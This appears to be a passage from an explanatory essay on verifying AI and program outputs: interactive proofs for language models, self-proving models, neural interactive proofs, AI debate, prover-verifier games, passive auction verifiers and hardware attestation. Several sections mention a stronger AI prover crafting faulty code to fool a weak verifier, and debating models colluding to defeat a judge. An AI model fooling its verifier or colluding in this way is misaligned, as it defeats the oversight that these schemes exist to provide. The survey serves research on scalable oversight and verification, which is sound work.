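An interactive proof normally convinces only the verifier that asked the questions, since anyone else might suspect that the two sides had agreed on them in advance. A prover can instead calculate each question from the exchange so far, using a function whose output it can't predict or steer, and publish the proof for anyone to check. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), which applies interactive proofs to language models, stresses that each question must depend on the entire preceding exchange, because a prover that learned a question early could tailor its answers. Published proofs of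 this kind usually offer a weaker guarantee, which holds only against provers with limited computing power.

### Training a system to prove its answers

Researchers can also train a model to prove its answers. A model that is 99% accurate on average may still be wrong on the one input the agent cares about. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Paradise and colleagues (2024) train models to prove each answer to a fixed verifier, which rejects wrong answers on every input, whichever model produced them. The trained model proves most of its answers but not all, so the verifier sometimes rejects a correct one.

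Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove its answer. The proof is short. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6 because 6 divides both numbers and 6 = 3 × 30 − 84, so any number that divides both must also divide 6. The developer handles the training, and the agent only has to do some arithmetic. But somebody has to write the verifier by hand, which is possible only for problems that already have a suitable kind of proof.

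In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) let the verifier learn which questions to ask. They have in mind a weak but trusted AI verifier that must judge whether code from a stronger system, the prover, does what a plain-language description requires, when turning that description into a formal specification is impractical. They treat the exchange as a game in which the verifier tries to decide correctly and the prover tries to get its code accepted.

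In an earlier version of this game, the prover sends a single message. Hammond and Adam-Day show that in that version, neither good play nor a valid proof system guarantees the other. In their version, the two sides exchange several messages and the verifier commits to its strategy first, as the inspector did when announcing a schedule. The solutions of this game are exactly the valid proof systems, provided the verifier minimises its worst-case error rather than its average error.

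That condition is hard to meet, because training normally reduces average error on a set of examples. A verifier that does well on those examples may still accept faulty code that a prover has designed to fool it. The theorem therefore gives developers a training target but doesn't guarantee that a particular trained verifier is sound.

Another proposal, debate, has two provers argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Suppose they disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the intermediate result halfway through. If they agree, the mistake is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. After about 20 questions, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The judge reaches the right answer as long as one prover is honest and competent, so the method fails if they collude.

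Questions that call for human judgement rarely divide so neatly. Hammond and Adam-Day review several experiments with language models. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser, but only slightly better than with no help. They suspected that the gain was small because they hadn't trained the models to debate. When Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate, judges became more accurate in debates but not with a single adviser. Kirchner and colleagues found that training a prover and a verifier together made the prover more accurate and the verifier harder to fool. These results are encouraging, but higher average accuracy is much weaker than the guarantee that a fixed verifier gives.

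Training a model to give answers that a verifier can follow may make the answers less accurate, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to write a checkable argument for the first model's answer. If the answer is wrong, a sound verifier should reject the argument.

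People who check answers also make mistakes, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets one limit on how often a person accepts a false claim and another on how often they fail to verify a true one. It doesn't assume that mistakes in successive rounds are independent.

### One proof for many partners

People discussing program games have pointed out that, to gain others' trust, a program should find a proof about itself and show it to everyone it meets. Suppose finding the proof takes P units of computation, checking it takes v, and the program has n partners. If every partner searches for the proof separately, the total is nP. If the program's owner finds it once and each partner checks it, the total is P + nv.

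P is 7.5 seconds and v is 2 milliseconds if we use figures close to those for the packet filters. If a thousand kernels each found the proof, they would take more than two hours in total, while finding and publishing it once and checking it a thousand times would take 9.5 seconds. The owner may also find the proof more easily than a stranger would, because the owner wrote the program and knows why it should work.

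Every partner has to be able to use the proof. FairBot, for example, decides separately about each opponent, so a proof that it cooperates with one program is of little use to another. Its owner could instead prove a general statement, such as "it cooperates with any program that supplies a valid proof of cooperation". A program designed this way checks the proofs others supply and never has to search for them.

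The saving doesn't by itself give the owner a reason to supply the proof. In the delegation example, agents that are 95% confident delegate anyway, so the owner gains nothing by proving the property to them. Agents that are 70% confident would refuse without a proof. If the owner gains 2 from each of these agents that delegates after seeing the proof, a proof that costs 100 breaks even after 50 of them.

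Once proofs become common, the owner also has to consider that lacking one makes a program look worse. Suppose 80% of good programs come with a proof and bad programs never do. An agent that is initially 95% confident that a program is good should lower its confidence to 79% if the program has no proof, which is too low to delegate. With these payoffs, agents should start refusing unproved programs once about 53% of good programs carry proofs. The owners of the remaining good programs then have to supply proofs or lose their partners.

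### When the overhead is worth paying

In *Passive Verification of the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms in Open Environments*, Kang and Parkes (2006) point out that a multi-million-dollar auction of government bonds easily justifies cryptographic proofs. They doubt that everyday transactions between software agents do, such as buying a song or reserving a table. Preventing a 1% chance of a rigged auction that would cost the bidders $1 million is worth $10,000, while preventing the same chance of a $20 loss on a dinner reservation is worth 20 cents.

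A proof about the reservation program could still be worthwhile because it would cover every reservation, whereas a proof that a particular run was correct has to be worth the effort for that run alone.

For everyday markets, Kang and Parkes propose a passive verifier, a trusted program that sees every bid and result and can veto a result. It looks for evidence that somebody could have gained by lying, which would mean the market isn't strategyproof. In one of their examples, a bidder pays 10 for two items that are together worth 10 to it, so it gains nothing. The verifier's records show that a different bid against the same rival would have won one item for 5. Since that item was worth 5.5 to the bidder, lying would have gained it 0.5, and the verifier rejects the market.

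This verifier never rejects a strategyproof market, so it is complete from the start. It becomes fully sound only after seeing every possible combination of bids. With ten bidders and ten possible valuations each, it may have to keep records for 10^9 combinations of the other bidders' valuations. Kang and Parkes suggest restricting how the market sets prices so that each bidder's price depends on only a few other bidders. If it depends on two, 100 combinations are enough. They also show that the verifier can sometimes assure a bidder that honesty is its best strategy before seeing all the combinations.

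### Proving which code is running

A proof about a program is useless if the other party shows the agent one program and runs another. Research on program games usually avoids this problem by assuming that each player has the other's real source code. Proof-carrying code avoids it because the kernel runs the same code it checked. An agent that checks each answer also doesn't need to know which program produced it. The problem remains when an agent depends on the behavior of a program running on someone else's computer, as Alice does with Bobble's AI.

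Hardware attestation is one solution. A chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When a program starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with this key. The agent then checks whether the fingerprint matches that of the code it has a proof about. This takes little extra computation, because the chip doesn't have to prove each step the program performs.

The agent has to trust the manufacturer and believe that nobody has extracted the key. The other party often physically holds the chip, and anyone who steals a single key can use it to forge an attestation for any program. Attestation is therefore least reliable when the stakes are high enough to justify the effort of stealing a key.

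Cryptographic proofs of execution do not rely on the chip. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, the two sides first agree on a language model. The prover then shows that an output came from running that model, by reducing a claim about the last layer to one about the layer before, and so on back to the input. The verifier never computes the layers in between. The researchers built a prototype that needs no live exchange, but their experiments did not measure its security.

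Such a proof takes much more work to produce than a signature. Even in iSMC, where Czerner and colleagues designed the model checker and the proof system together, proving at least doubled the server's total work. For a large language model, doubling the computation for every answer would be a serious expense. The proof establishes only that the agreed model produced the answer, not that the answer is right or that the model is safe. An agent that cares about correctness or safety needs separate evidence about the model.

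Some owners will want to keep their code secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim is true without revealing anything else, so an owner could in principle prove that a private program has a property and that the same program produced a given result. The proof would protect secrets like the business partner's password, which a reader of the full code could exploit.

None of these methods shows that the other party isn't running a second program. Bobble could run an honest AI on an attested chip while another computer empties Alice's account. One suggestion is to make Bobble use up its spare computing power on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. This works only if Alice knows how much computing power Bobble has, and Bobble could hide some of it or solve the puzzles faster than she expects.

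Another suggestion is for the two sides to build a new program together on neutral ground, where both can watch, and let it act for them. Alice could also arrange for the bank to accept only instructions signed with a key that the attested AI holds. She would then have to verify that the AI never releases or misuses the key, but she wouldn't need to know what else Bobble was running.
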